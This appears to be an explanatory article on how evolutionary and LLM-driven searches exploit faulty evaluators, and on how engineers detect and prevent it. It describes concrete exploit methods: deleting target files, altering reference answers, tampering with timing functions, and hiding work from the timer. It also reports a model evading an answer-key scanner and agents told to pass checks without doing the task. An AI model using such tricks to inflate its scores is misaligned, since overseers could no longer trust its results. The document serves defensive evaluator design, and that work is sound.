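# Detecting exploited behaviours in designs produced by evolutionary search

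## How evolutionary search produces exploits

In evolutionary search, a program makes many variants of a design, an automatic rule scores each variant, and the best scorers become the parents of the next batch. Engineers have used the method to design robot gaits, circuits, antennas and software, and mathematicians use it to look for constructions that nobody has found by hand. Selection depends only on the score, so if a flaw in the simulator, the tests or the scoring rule lets a useless design score well, the search keeps that design and uses it as a parent.

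In 1994, Karl Sims evolved creatures in a simulated three-dimensional world. Each creature was a set of connected blocks with a small neural network that applied torque at the joints, and both the body and the network could evolve. Sims wanted creatures that walked, so he scored each one on its average ground velocity over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) reports that the search produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over instead of walking. Some somersaulted as they fell, which carried them a bit further.

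A tall body can score well just by falling over. A rigid column of height *h* has its centre of mass at *h*/2, and toppling about its base moves that point roughly *h*/2 to one side. Averaged over ten seconds, this gives a horizontal speed of about *h*/20 per second without any limb moving. Doubling the height doubles the score, and a small mutation is enough to make a block longer, whereas a working gait needs limbs and a controller that fit each other. A decent walker would score higher, because a fall happens only once, but the first generations contain no decent walkers.

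Sims fixed this by letting every creature collapse before measuring it. The simulator ran without friction or muscle force until the creature's centre of mass stopped sinking. *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, his web page on the project, shows a reel of outtakes with other unexpected ways of cheating.

Repairing a fitness function (the rule that turns measured behaviour into a score) can also replace one exploit with another. Peter Krcah later bred similar creatures to jump, and first scored them on the highest point their centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, and occasionally a motionless tower. He then changed the score to the height above ground of the block that started lowest, and some scores improved nearly tenfold. When Krcah watched the creatures, he saw a design with a heavy head on a long thin pole. It kicked its foot off the ground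 and fell head first, so the foot swung up into the air.

### The loop

A classical run starts with a population of candidate designs. Sims usually used 300 virtual creatures, each stored as a data structure listing its parts, joints and neural connections. The program built each creature from its description and ran it in the simulator, and the fitness function scored its behaviour as a single number. Sims kept the top fifth, 60 creatures, and replaced the other 240 with offspring of those 60, made by copying one parent with random changes or splicing two parents. Higher scorers got more offspring. The program repeated this process for 50 to 100 generations, so a long run scored about 24,000 creatures.

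In many newer systems, a language model writes the variations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes one such search using AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs. The search began with a single seed program. At each step, the system gave the model high-scoring programs as examples, the model wrote new ones, and an automatic evaluator scored them. The model does not learn during the search, as *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) notes of the same method, so all the improvement is in the collection of programs.

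Evolutionary search often contains a second search. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a "search mode" in which each evolved program is itself a search procedure. The program gets a fixed time budget, and its score is the quality of the best mathematical construction it finds in that time. Both the evolutionary search and the evolved programs therefore look for whatever the scoring code rates highly, and either can exploit a fault in that code.

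Search with a language model differs from the classical loop mainly in the size and aim of its steps. A random mutation lengthens a block or swaps an instruction. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Finds A Way* that a language model can rewrite a whole function in a way that makes sense. The programs it writes also run on a computer where they may be able to reach the scoring code. The selection step is the same as in 1994, with a number as its only input.

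### Four kinds of exploit

The evaluator is everything that produces a design's score: the simulator or tests, the measuring code and the fitness function. An exploit is a behaviour that raises the score through a feature of the evaluator or its surroundings that the intended task does not share. For example, Sims's evaluator started each creature upright, which gave it potential energy that the intended task, walking across a plain, does not provide.

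Some exploits arise because **the goal is stated wrongly**. The simulator is sound and the code runs as written, but the fitness score measures the wrong thing. The falling creatures are one example. Another is an optical system evolved by Christian Gagné and colleagues, which beat the best previously known designs by a factor of two but contained a lens more than 20 metres thick, which the specification did not rule out.

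**A flaw in the simulator or tests** can produce exploits even when the goal is reasonable, because the evaluator models the world incorrectly or fails to check something. William Punch worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using an energy model that the physicists had vetted well. The search put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists patched the model, but the next run broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. Sims's swimmers also exploited a simulator flaw by drawing free energy from errors in numerical integration.

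*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a similar case in software. The evolved programs had to choose which entries to keep, within a fixed budget, in a language model's memory of the text it has already processed. Two of four runs in one sweep scored 95.6, the same score as the model with its full memory. The winning code had lost the step that cuts the list of entries down to the budget, so it returned every entry, and the evaluator never checked the list's length.

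**Interference with the evaluator.** Some candidates change the scoring code, its data or what it measures. GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs, once scored its candidates by comparing their output with target files. After several generations, many programs that were plainly still broken got perfect scores at the same time. One candidate had deleted the target files, and the test code awarded full marks when it found none. The other candidates got full marks too, so after interference, even the score of a candidate that did not interfere no longer measures its quality. Alex Novikov told Dharna and colleagues of a more elaborate case in FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind system. An evolved program located the reference answer in memory and altered it to make the target easier. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which deals with mathematicians' work with AlphaEvolve,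 a user described a candidate that defined a new type of list with its own meaning of "length".

**Dependence on accidental conditions.** In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave, on a board from which they had deliberately left out the capacitors. The resulting circuit got a near-perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency jumped about. It was a radio receiver that amplified signals from nearby computers, which were stable enough over the 2-millisecond sampling window to pass for an oscillation. Evolved designs can also depend on accidental patterns in data. Kai Olav Ellefsen and colleagues evolved neural networks to learn which objects were food and which were poison, but the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of what they sensed. Food and poison had always strictly alternated, so the networks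 only needed to reverse their previous answer.

These kinds overlap. Dharna and colleagues sort their cases into flawed objectives and flawed environments, but concede that the classification can depend on how the problem was fixed. One of their examples uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Agents in the game StarCraft II ran out of the zone where the training code controlled them, and the game's built-in player then took over and fought well. The researchers repaired the boundary, so the case counts as a flawed environment. If they had instead added a penalty for leaving, it would have counted as a flawed objective. The evolved radio also fits both categories, because its fitness function rewarded any strong output, even noise.

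The distinction is still useful because different checks catch different kinds of exploit. More accurate physics would never have exposed Sims's mistake, since a tall creature also falls over in the real world, but it would have exposed Punch's at once. Rerunning the KV-cache program on the same evaluator would have returned 95.6 every time. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) similarly argues that exploiting visible tests and manipulating the execution environment are distinct mechanisms that should not be pooled into a single rate.

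### What the collected stories can support

Many of these cases come from two collections, and it matters how the stories were selected. Lehman and colleagues sent a call to their field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes as what they call a "greatest hits" collection. The people involved told their own stories and became co-authors. The sequel by Dharna and colleagues appeared in August 2026 with 26 stories, of which 16 are new first-hand accounts and the rest come from papers, interviews and blog posts. It also covers reinforcement learning and language models, and mostly leaves out staged demonstrations, which researchers set up to see whether a system will misbehave.

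These cases are good evidence that exploits happen to competent people and in very different evaluators, but poor evidence of how often, because nobody counted the runs that produced nothing worth reporting. Lehman and colleagues think that a gap between the intended and the actual selection criterion is probably the most common surprise in their field, but they base this on experience rather than a survey. The AlphaEvolve users in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* also found exploits common and hard to foresee, but the paper gives no rate. The KV-cache sweep did count all its runs, but there were only four, all on one evaluator.

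The published record probably understates how common exploits are. Researchers who hit one usually fix the bug, rerun the experiment and report only the final version, as Lehman and colleagues complain. Both collections also contain only exploits that somebody caught, so they omit any subtle enough to pass for a good design. For anyone who has to audit a design, that is the worse gap. The collections are also not independent, since Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune co-wrote both, and both include the story of Sims's creatures.

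### Surprising designs that are sound

Lehman and colleagues also collected designs that looked like exploits but weren't. Babak Hodjat was testing an evolutionary system on the multiplexer problem, where a program must pick out one input signal and forward it. The system returned a solution that seemed to have too few rules to work. The experimenters suspected a bug in the fitness calculation, but when they ran the solution on every possible case, it got all of them right. It needed so few rules because it relied on the order in which the logic engine evaluates them. The designer had not considered this order, but relying on it is legitimate because the engine uses the same order in real use as in the test. The same rules might fail on another engine.

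In another example, Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted to make a six-legged robot robust against damage. They searched in simulation for the fastest gait for each combination of how much each foot touched the ground, and expected to find none for the combination in which no foot touched it. The search found a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows, which is a valid solution for a robot that may lose the use of its feet.

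In other cases, whether a behaviour is an exploit depends on what the designer wanted. Laura Grabowski and colleagues evolved digital organisms to follow a trail of nutrients, with a penalty for stepping off it and no way to sense its end. One organism got a perfect score by counting its steps and stopping exactly where the trail ended. Lehman and colleagues list this among the valid solutions, and if the task was to follow that particular trail, they are right. Someone who wanted organisms that could follow trails of any length would have to call it an exploit. An auditor therefore needs to settle what the intended task includes before looking at the design, to avoid judging it by how odd it looks.

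### Selection also picks out error

The stories show what exploits look like. Why a search should run into them so readily is a matter of statistics. Write a candidate's score as

score = true quality + error,

where true quality is what the design would achieve on the intended task, and error is everything else in the number, whether luck or a fault in the evaluator. Across all candidates the error may average zero. Across the winners it doesn't, because a candidate can reach the top through high quality or through a large positive error, and the typical winner has some of both.

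Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, work this out for loops that keep the better-scoring version of something. In its simplest form the derivation goes as follows. Suppose quality varies between candidates around a mean *m* with standard deviation *s*, the error has mean zero and standard deviation *e*, and the two are independent and normally distributed. The variance of the scores is then *s*² + *e*². For a candidate that scored *S*, the expected quality is

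*m* + *h*² (*S* − *m*), with *h*² = *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²).

The rest of its lead, (1 − *h*²)(*S* − *m*), is expected error. Now take the best of *N* candidates. On average it scores κ√(*s*² + *e*²) above the mean, where κ is the expected maximum of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution: about 1.03 for *N* = 4 and 1.77 for *N* = 16. Multiplying the two expressions gives the average amount by which the winner's score overstates its quality:

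κ*e*² / √(*s*² + *e*²).

Suppose *s* and *e* are both 10 points. The best of 4 candidates then scores 14.6 points above the average, and half of that lead, 7.3 points, is error. The best of 16 leads by 25 points, of which 12.5 are error. Adding candidates increases quality and error in the same proportion. Error makes up a larger share of the lead when the candidates resemble each other, as they tend to late in a run. With *s* = 2 and *e* = 10, the best of 16 leads by 18 points, of which more than 17 are error.

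Hu and Tang also measured the effect. They had small language models rewrite their own task instructions, four rewrites at a time, and kept the best rewrite if it beat the current instruction on a fixed set of test items. They used a further 600 items, which never influenced selection, as a held-out check. With 16 selection items, the final score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. GEPA, an evolutionary optimiser for instructions, showed a similar effect. With 16 items, its measured improvement on a set of banking queries was 18.8 points, but the real improvement was 1.2 points, which is within measurement error of zero. These experiments evolved only instructions, so the sizes of the gaps won't carry over to program code or robots, but the mechanism should apply wherever scores contain error.

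Luck and evaluator faults both contribute to the error term, but an instruction that scores well on 16 items by luck is not an exploit. The effect of luck shrinks as the test set grows, and offspring tested on fresh items don't inherit it. A fault in the evaluator adds the same amount to the score at every evaluation, and offspring that inherit the behaviour gain the same amount.

More data of the same kind may not help against such faults. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example in which analysts meet the usual standards. Their predictive model is accurate and well calibrated, their data come from randomised treatments, and they split their sample. Yet the decision the model rates best has a real payoff of zero, because optimisation has moved it into a region where data are sparse and the model is badly wrong. The example is stylised,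 but like Punch's carbon atoms, it shows that a model can be right almost everywhere and still be wrong at the optimum.

### Rare faults

If the evaluator's errors are normally distributed, the overstatement of the best design's score grows slowly as the search gets larger. But evaluator faults are often rare and enormous, so the overstatement can depend heavily on how many candidates the search tries.

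If one candidate in 10,000 triggers a fault in the evaluator, an engineer who tests the evaluator on 100 random candidates has about a 1% chance (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰) of seeing the fault, and will almost certainly conclude that the evaluator works. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once would take about 30,000 random trials. A search that scores 100,000 candidates has about a 99.995% chance of triggering the fault, and will trigger it ten times on average. At the scale of Sims's runs, with 24,000 creatures, the chance is about 91%.

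A tester who hit the fault would see one odd result in a long list, but an evolutionary search breeds from that result. Suppose the top 60 candidates in a population of 300 survive and have four offspring each, and one candidate gets an unbeatable score from the fault. If all its descendants inherit the trick, 5 candidates carry it in the next generation, then 25, then 125, more than enough to fill all 60 surviving places. If mutation breaks the trick in half of the offspring, this takes one generation longer. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes the same danger in searches that use language models, where one inflated score can dominate the choice of parents and make the rest of the run effectively meaningless.

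The calculation treats candidates as independent random draws, but offspring resemble their parents. A search can therefore use its whole budget without coming near an isolated fault. But many faults can be reached through small changes that each raise the score. A slightly taller creature falls slightly further, so each step towards the tower scores a little higher than the last. The search will find faults like that much sooner than a rate of one in 10,000 among random designs suggests.

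People who test things by hand also don't choose what to try at random; they try what a sensible user would try. A team at the University of Freiburg used an evolutionary algorithm to play the Atari game Q\*bert, and it found a sequence of moves that completes the first level without the game advancing to the second. Instead, the platforms blink and the score keeps rising. The algorithm scored nearly a million points, while the previous best was around 24,000. The original developers, who had worked on a different version of the game, did not know of the bug, even after people had played the game for decades.

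## Preparing the evaluator before the search starts

Anyone starting an evolutionary search can expect it to find faults like the one in Q\*bert, and can prepare the evaluator beforehand. This takes time, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports a large overhead in building a sound environment for AlphaEvolve. But a fault discovered halfway through a run casts doubt on every score recorded since a candidate first exploited it.

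### Writing down the task

The engineer should first describe in ordinary words what the design has to do, and then list what the score leaves out. Marc Schoenauer used an evolutionary search to infer the layers of rock underground from the echoes of controlled explosions. He scored each layout with a standard criterion from geology, based on how the waves align, and the search found layouts with very high scores. Lehman and colleagues report that an expert who examined them found chaotic piles of polyhedral rocks that nobody with experience of seismic data could accept. The score did not measure geological plausibility. If Schoenauer had listed that omission before the search, he would have known what to check first.

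Sometimes the score differs from the goal on purpose. One of the mathematicians in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* wanted to slice every edge of a figure with as few hyperplanes as possible. Improvements were so rare that the search had nothing to guide it, so the mathematician and the AlphaEvolve team discussed partial credit for slicing most of the edges. The mathematician warned that "the 99% case is very different from the 100% case". *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), which gives advice on using language models to search for faster computer systems, also recommends smooth scores, because they let a search improve in small steps. But with partial credit, the top-scoring design may still fall just short of the goal, so the evaluator should report the strict result, such as whether the design slices every edge, as a separate number.

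The description will probably change, since few of the mathematicians knew exactly what they wanted at the start. Each version should have a date to show whether it came before or after a given winner.

### Conditions every valid design must meet

Some requirements should be conditions of validity, so that a design that breaks them gets no score at all. If breaking a rule only loses a design 10 points and gains it 30, the search will favour designs that break it. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* adopted such a condition after an evolved program kept the whole memory it was meant to trim. For policies that pick entries one by one, its evaluator now checks that the program returns exactly the budgeted number of entries, with no duplicates and none out of range, and rejects any program that fails as invalid before measuring quality.

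Conditions missing from an evaluator usually look obvious afterwards. MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg, a program-repair system, on a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. The repaired program always returned an empty list, which is never out of order. When another fitness function limited processor time, GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used none. In *Let the Barbarians In*, a program had to spread work evenly over the "experts", the sub-networks that make up some language models. It achieved a high balance by giving 97% of them zero weight.

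An easy way to find such gaps is to score a few worthless candidates by hand: one that returns nothing, one that returns everything, one that returns its input unchanged, and one that never finishes. If any of them scores well, the evaluator is missing a condition. This test would have exposed both the empty list and the untrimmed memory.

*Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, tests its grading program more systematically, by altering correct solutions. Some alterations should keep the solution valid and others should spoil it, and the test checks whether the grader can tell them apart. The harmless alterations are needed because a condition can also be too strict. A rule that a robot must walk on its feet would have rejected the six-legged robot that walked on its elbows.

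The evaluator also needs a rule for its own failures, so that a crash, a missing file or an error never earns a good score. In 1997, students at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One evolved player won many games by requesting a move extremely far away. Its opponents enlarged their copy of the board to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. *Let the Barbarians In* describes a similar program that caught the error from an undefined memory limit and carried on, so the limit never applied.

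### Reserving held-out checks

A held-out check works only if nothing from it reaches the search, so the engineer has to set it aside before the first run. *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this when testing how well language models can improve an agent's harness, the code that gives the agent its tools and instructions. One model, the evolver, repeatedly edits the harness, and a second, fixed model uses it to carry out tasks. The evolver can test its edits on 160 validation tasks up to 20 times. The benchmark withholds another 448 tasks until the evolver has submitted a final version. Huang and colleagues sorted the tasks by difficulty and split each difficulty band at random, so a lower score on the held-out tasks can't simply mean that those tasks were harder.

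The size of the reserve limits how small a difference in scores it can detect. Suppose each task gives a pass or a fail, and about half pass. The standard error is then √(0.25/160), or 4 points, for a score on 160 tasks and 2.4 points for a score on 448 tasks. The difference between the two scores has a standard error of 4.6 points, so a gap of less than about 9 points could be luck.

A test labelled "held-out" can still influence the search. The KV-cache project uses that label for its second test stage, but the stage supplies three quarters of the score that determines which programs enter the archive of possible parents. A test that helps decide which candidates survive is part of the fitness function. A test that is actually held out could use a second simulator, or inputs from a distribution the search never sees. It becomes slightly less independent each time someone uses it to choose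 between designs.

### Keeping the candidate away from the evaluator

When one GenProg candidate deleted the target files, three faults combined to give every program a perfect score: candidates had permission to delete the files, the evaluator gave full marks for a missing file, and all the candidates shared the same files. If the researchers had only given each candidate a fresh copy, the program that deleted its copy would still have scored perfectly and become a parent. If they had only counted a missing file as a failure, the deletion would have earned nothing, but every later candidate would have failed too. Removing permission to delete would have protected the files. An evaluator should have all three protections, because an engineer can't be sure that any one is complete.

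Candidates shouldn't be able to read the evaluator's data either, since the FunSearch program that altered the reference answer first had to find it in memory. Protecting the evaluator's code is also not enough if that code relies on objects the candidate made. AlphaEvolve cannot modify the user's evaluation function, but the candidate that made a list with its own meaning of "length" could still exploit one, because the function took the length from the list itself. A safer evaluator accepts only plain data, such as numbers and text, and does all the measuring itself.

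Limiting what the search can change also helps. *Let the Barbarians In* reports that exploits were more frequent and more subtle when the language model could rewrite a whole file than when it could only make limited edits. If whole-file rewrites are necessary, the paper advises engineers to first remove any code that doesn't need to evolve.

In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) automated the separation for Terminal Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents. The checks originally ran in the same workspace the agent had just used. The new method runs a known correct solution and lists the files it creates or changes. When an agent finishes, the method copies only the listed files into a fresh sandbox and runs the checks there. This more than halved Claude Opus 5's success rate when the researchers told the Anthropic model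 to pass the checks without doing the tasks.

Evo-Bench has a harder problem because its evolver needs access to the expected answers to the validation tasks and the full record of every attempt to diagnose failures. Huang and colleagues therefore put the evolver and the agent it improves in separate sandboxes. The evolver can write only to the harness and a scratch area. The agent gets a read-only copy of the harness, a task description without answers or scoring fields, and a fresh workspace. The scoring code and the count of evaluations stay outside both sandboxes. The evolver could still write validation answers into the harness, so the framework also scans the harness code, and those answers would not help on the held-out tasks.

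Some Evo-Bench tasks require web searches, so an agent might find the benchmark's answers online. A scanner checks whatever the web and shell tools return for known signs of answer keys, and a confirmed match sets that trial's score to zero. Failed or blocked attempts carry no penalty. Because the scanner can miss paraphrased or encoded text, an auditor built on OpenAI's Codex also reads the complete record of every run. The auditor caught one of the nine models tested, MiniMax M3, evading the scanner, and Huang and colleagues set the affected trials to zero and recalculated the model's score. They give no error rate for the auditor, so it may have missed evasion by the other eight models.

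An engineer can also plant known weaknesses in the environment before the run, so that software can flag any use of them automatically. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) does this, and an earlier project in the same style planted a hidden solution file and flagged any agent that read it. These checks are reliable, but they detect only the use of planted weaknesses. The search system in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* uses a broader but less certain check, in which a separate agent reads the code of each candidate that passes evaluation. Candidates it flags as exploits can't become parents.

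### Criticism before the run

The AlphaEvolve study, first posted in May 2026, followed 11 mathematicians through more than 2,300 experiments over three months and interviewed them. An assistant turned each user's description of a problem into a starting program and an evaluation function. Users could run both in a sandbox and look at the scores and pictures before starting a search that might last days. At this stage, a critique agent also checked the new set-up for patterns matching exploits the AlphaEvolve team had already encountered. The agent was a language model with those exploits listed in its prompt.

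*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that the critique agent was effective at spotting common exploits before the search began and that users found it helpful. The paper doesn't count what the agent caught or compare experiments with and without it, and it acknowledges that evidence for these tools is limited. Exploits were still common once the searches were running. One user said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". A checklist of old cases can miss exploits like the redefined list.

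The mathematicians dealt with this by launching short exploratory runs, stopping them when something looked wrong, and restarting with a corrected evaluator before committing to a run of several days. A short run is a good test because the search itself can find flaws in the evaluator. Users also found that when they asked the assistant to update one function, it sometimes destroyed the rest of the evaluation code. Rescoring the worthless candidates after every change to the evaluator can help catch this damage.

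### Attacking the evaluator

An engineer can have a language model attack an evaluator instead of comparing the evaluator with a list of old exploits. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) built a loop of three agents to do this in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*. The hacker tries to pass a task's checks without doing the work. If it succeeds, the fixer studies the attack and changes the evaluator to block it. The solver then attempts the task honestly, and the change stays only if the solver passes. The hacker then attacks the repaired evaluator. The loop ends when the hacker fails three times in a row or after ten rounds.

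The hacker can read the evaluator's code, which helps it find exploits that are hard to guess. KernelBench, for example, scores candidate programs on how much faster they run on a graphics processor than a reference program. The score is the reference's running time divided by the candidate's, so a candidate can also raise it by slowing the reference down. A hacker with the code did this on one task and got a reported speed-up of 93,862 times. No attacker without the code found this exploit in 49 attempts.

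Zhong and colleagues ran the loop with a small model, Gemini 3 Flash, and then tested the repaired evaluators against the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, which couldn't see the code. On KernelBench, the stronger model's success rate fell from 76% to 0%, and from 62% to 0% when it had descriptions of publicly known exploits. The KernelBench results come from a single task, though all the benchmark's tasks share one evaluator. On 77 Terminal Bench tasks, the rate fell from 39% to 17%, but only from 50% to 39% when the model had the exploit descriptions.

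The repairs also made the evaluators reject honest work. On Terminal Bench, the share of honest attempts that passed fell from 76.1% to 65.2%. In one task, debugging a statistical model, the fixer added a comparison with reference calculations. This blocked attackers who faked the result, but it also failed honest solvers who had legitimately changed the formula. On KernelBench, the final evaluator rejected every honest attempt. To save money, Zhong and colleagues had replaced the solver with a fixed reference solution, so nobody noticed when the fixer blocked a standard way of loading custom code that the reference didn't use. After one more repair, 98% of Gemini's honest attempts and 92% of those by Claude Opus 4.7 passed, and still no attacks succeeded. Such a mistake could easily go unnoticed in an evolutionary search, because the search breeds only from designs that pass.

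The October version by Zeng and colleagues first separates the checks from the agent's workspace, then runs the loop with stricter tests of each repair. A reviewer looks for weakened or altered checks, the evaluator must accept stored solutions known to be good, and a fresh solver must complete the task without hints. In one case the repaired evaluator accepted all 11 stored solutions, but the fresh solver's program needed a file that the repair no longer let through, so the fixer restored it. The table gives Opus 5's results on 102 Terminal Bench tasks, as percentages of attempts. The loop used a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

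| Evaluator | Honest attempts that pass | Attacks without help | Attacks with known exploits | Attacks with the evaluator's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1 | 69.9 | 95.4 | 99.3 |
| Checks in a separate sandbox | 94.4 | 30.1 | 18.3 | 96.1 |
| After the loop | 91.2 | 12.1 | 5.2 | 63.1 |

Separation accounted for most of the protection against attackers who couldn't see the code, but almost none of the protection against those who could. Without the tests of each repair, the last figure in the table would have been 57.5% instead of 63.1%, but only 71.2% of honest attempts would have passed. The loop cost about $1.45 per task in model fees on Terminal Bench and $4.42 on KernelBench.

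It isn't obvious which column applies to an evolutionary search. The agents in these experiments were instructed to cheat, whereas a search cheats only if cheating scores well. A search also doesn't need to read the evaluator's code to learn about it, because it gets a score for every candidate and may try thousands. The last column may therefore be the better guide for a long run. If so, the October results for KernelBench are discouraging, because after the loop Opus 5 never succeeded without the code but succeeded in 81.1% of its attacks with it.

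### Faults that preparation misses

One KernelBench task is to find a faster way to average a large array. The hacker first tampered with the stored reference results, then copied them, then changed the reference program. After the fixer had blocked all three exploits, the hacker gave correct answers during the correctness check and worthless ones during timing. When the fixer checked the timed answers too, the hacker computed the answer once and reused it. The fixer responded with new inputs for every run, the hacker failed three times, and the loop labelled the evaluator robust. Opus 5 then found another exploit by moving the work to the main processor, which the timer didn't measure.

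Three failed attempts to exploit the evaluator are weak evidence that it is secure. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, all three fail with probability (1 − *p*)³, which is 51% when *p* is 20%. At 95% confidence, three failures rule out only success rates above 63%. Ruling out rates above 5% takes 59 failures in a row, and even that would not limit the success rate of a stronger attacker.

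Repairs can also create openings. After Zhong and colleagues ran their loop with a hacker that couldn't read the code, known exploits worked in 50.7% of attempts on Terminal Bench, up from 42.9%. They suspect that attackers used the extra scripts the fixer had added. Some faults can't be fixed by changing the checks. One task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times so that nobody can recover it, but from inside the sandbox the result looks the same as ordinary deletion.

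Every method of preparation depends on a person or a model thinking of the fault. The known exploits that survived best on Terminal Bench were ones people had discovered, and Zhong and colleagues say some of these require creative leaps that their agents still miss.

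## Reading scores and runs for signs of an exploit

Auditing a design means examining it beyond the score that selected it, and a long run produces far more candidates than anyone can audit. An engineer should always audit the design they intend to use, however ordinary its score looks, and can use the records of the run to decide which others to audit. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar division of work for NVIDIA's benchmark of programs that run on graphics processors. Automatic checks cover every program submitted, and people review only those that might become the new standard for scoring later programs.

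Ancestry also helps auditors find exploits, because offspring inherit them. In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026), language-model agents made up to 40 attempts at each of 59 programming tasks. Once an agent had used an exploit, its later attempts tended to repeat it. An auditor can therefore trace a suspicious candidate back to the first ancestor with an unusual score and check that ancestor first. If it uses an exploit, all its descendants need checking too.

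### Scores beyond a known limit

Some scores are impossible, and an auditor can recognise them without knowing how the design works. Systems such as Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer evolve programs for graphics processors and score them on speed. Suppose an operation has to move 2 GB of data through memory that transfers 3 TB per second. The transfer alone takes 2 × 10⁹ / (3 × 10¹²) seconds, or about 0.67 ms. A reported time of 0.002 ms would require memory more than 300 times faster, so either the program skipped most of the work or the timer did not measure most of it.

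Lin and colleagues calculate a limit of this kind for each of their 235 tasks. Their tool, SOLAR, traces a plain reference program to list its operations and the sizes of its arrays. From these it counts the arithmetic steps and the bytes that have to move, assuming that intermediate results never leave the chip. The limit is the larger of two times:

limit = max(arithmetic steps / steps per second, bytes moved / bytes per second).

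One task multiplies two matrices and adds a third. Moving its data, about 126 MB, takes 0.016 ms at the processor's 8 TB per second, but the arithmetic takes 0.06 ms, so the task can't run in less than 0.06 ms.

A time below the limit doesn't prove that the program uses an exploit, because the limit itself may be wrong. SOLAR considers the sizes of the arrays but not their values. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* describes a KernelBench task whose answer is always zero, because one of its steps subtracts a number from itself. A program can skip the large matrix multiplication, write zeros and pass. The researchers dropped the task because this shortcut, though arguably a valid optimisation, wasn't what the task was meant to test. Lin and colleagues treat a time below the limit as a reason to review both the limit and the program.

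The threshold also needs a margin for measurement noise, so the study of agents flags a program only if it runs more than 10% faster than the limit. The study calculates that limit for 16-bit arithmetic, even though the tasks supply 32-bit numbers, because the rules let programs use 16-bit arithmetic, which is faster. A limit for 32-bit arithmetic would have caused false alarms.

When the maximum possible score can't be calculated, the best legitimate score so far can serve as a rough limit. Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026), in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, searched for programs that plan cheap data transfers between cloud services, with a score of 1 / (1 + cost in dollars). They read the programs and found that some searched the running evaluator for its simulator, to test several plans and return the best. Legitimate programs scored about 0.01 at most, which is a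 cost of $99. The exploits typically scored above 0.015, a cost of less than $66, so the researchers discarded every program above 0.015. A cut-off like this is quick to apply, but it would also discard a real breakthrough and miss an exploit that scored 0.014, so it is better used to select programs for auditing than to reject them.

### What SOL-ExecBench rejected

Lin and colleagues combine the speed limit with other checks. They had agents improve programs over several rounds, each time with the option of building on valid programs from the round before. A language model first checks each submission's code for common forms of cheating. The evaluator then runs the program in a separate process and checks that the program starts no extra threads, returns ordinary arrays and leaves the timing functions at their original memory addresses. It also supplies a fresh copy of the inputs, at new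 addresses, for every timed run.

Each method can catch some exploits that the other misses. A runtime check can detect tampering even when it is disguised in the code, and a model reading the code can notice a trick for which nobody has written a runtime check. However, some submissions contained precompiled machine code stored as text, so reading the source revealed almost nothing about what the program would do.

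Together the runtime checks and the code analysis rejected 589 submissions, 14.5% of the total.

| Type of exploit | What the program did | Submissions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Lower precision | Calculated with less precise numbers than the task required, then converted the result back | 259 |
| Altered timing functions | Replaced the evaluator's timing functions so that they reported shorter times | 134 |
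| Hidden work | Put the work in a separate queue that the timer didn't record | 100 |
| Reused output | Saved the answer during the correctness check and returned it during timing | 67 |
| Other | Used less common tricks, such as skipping the calculation after passing one check | 29 |

The rate depends on whether the rules allow lower precision, which accounts for 44% of the rejections. Lin and colleagues allow it on some tasks if the results stay within tight tolerances, and the study of agents allows it throughout. Without that category, the rate would be about 8%. The table counts only the exploits that the checks caught.

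### Sudden jumps

A score that rises slowly and then leaps may reflect a good idea or a new exploit. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* describes a long run in which the untrimmed-memory exploit came back. At iteration 1073, the best program scored 90.7 on the second test stage. By iteration 1264, a new program led with 95.6. This score was suspicious because it matched that of the model with its full memory, even though the task was to discard 83% of that memory. The five-point gain alone would not have been alarming.

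The new program was again missing the step that trims the list. This time the step was in a function marked off limits by comments in the code. The search software didn't enforce those marks, and its standard instructions to the language model didn't mention them. An automatic comparison with the original file would have shown the forbidden edit immediately, and an engineer can run that comparison on every new top-scoring program with almost no effort.

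Earlier leaders are also worth keeping. The search had dropped the sound program from iteration 1073, but the researchers still had its results and reported them as the outcome of the run.

### Success that comes too early

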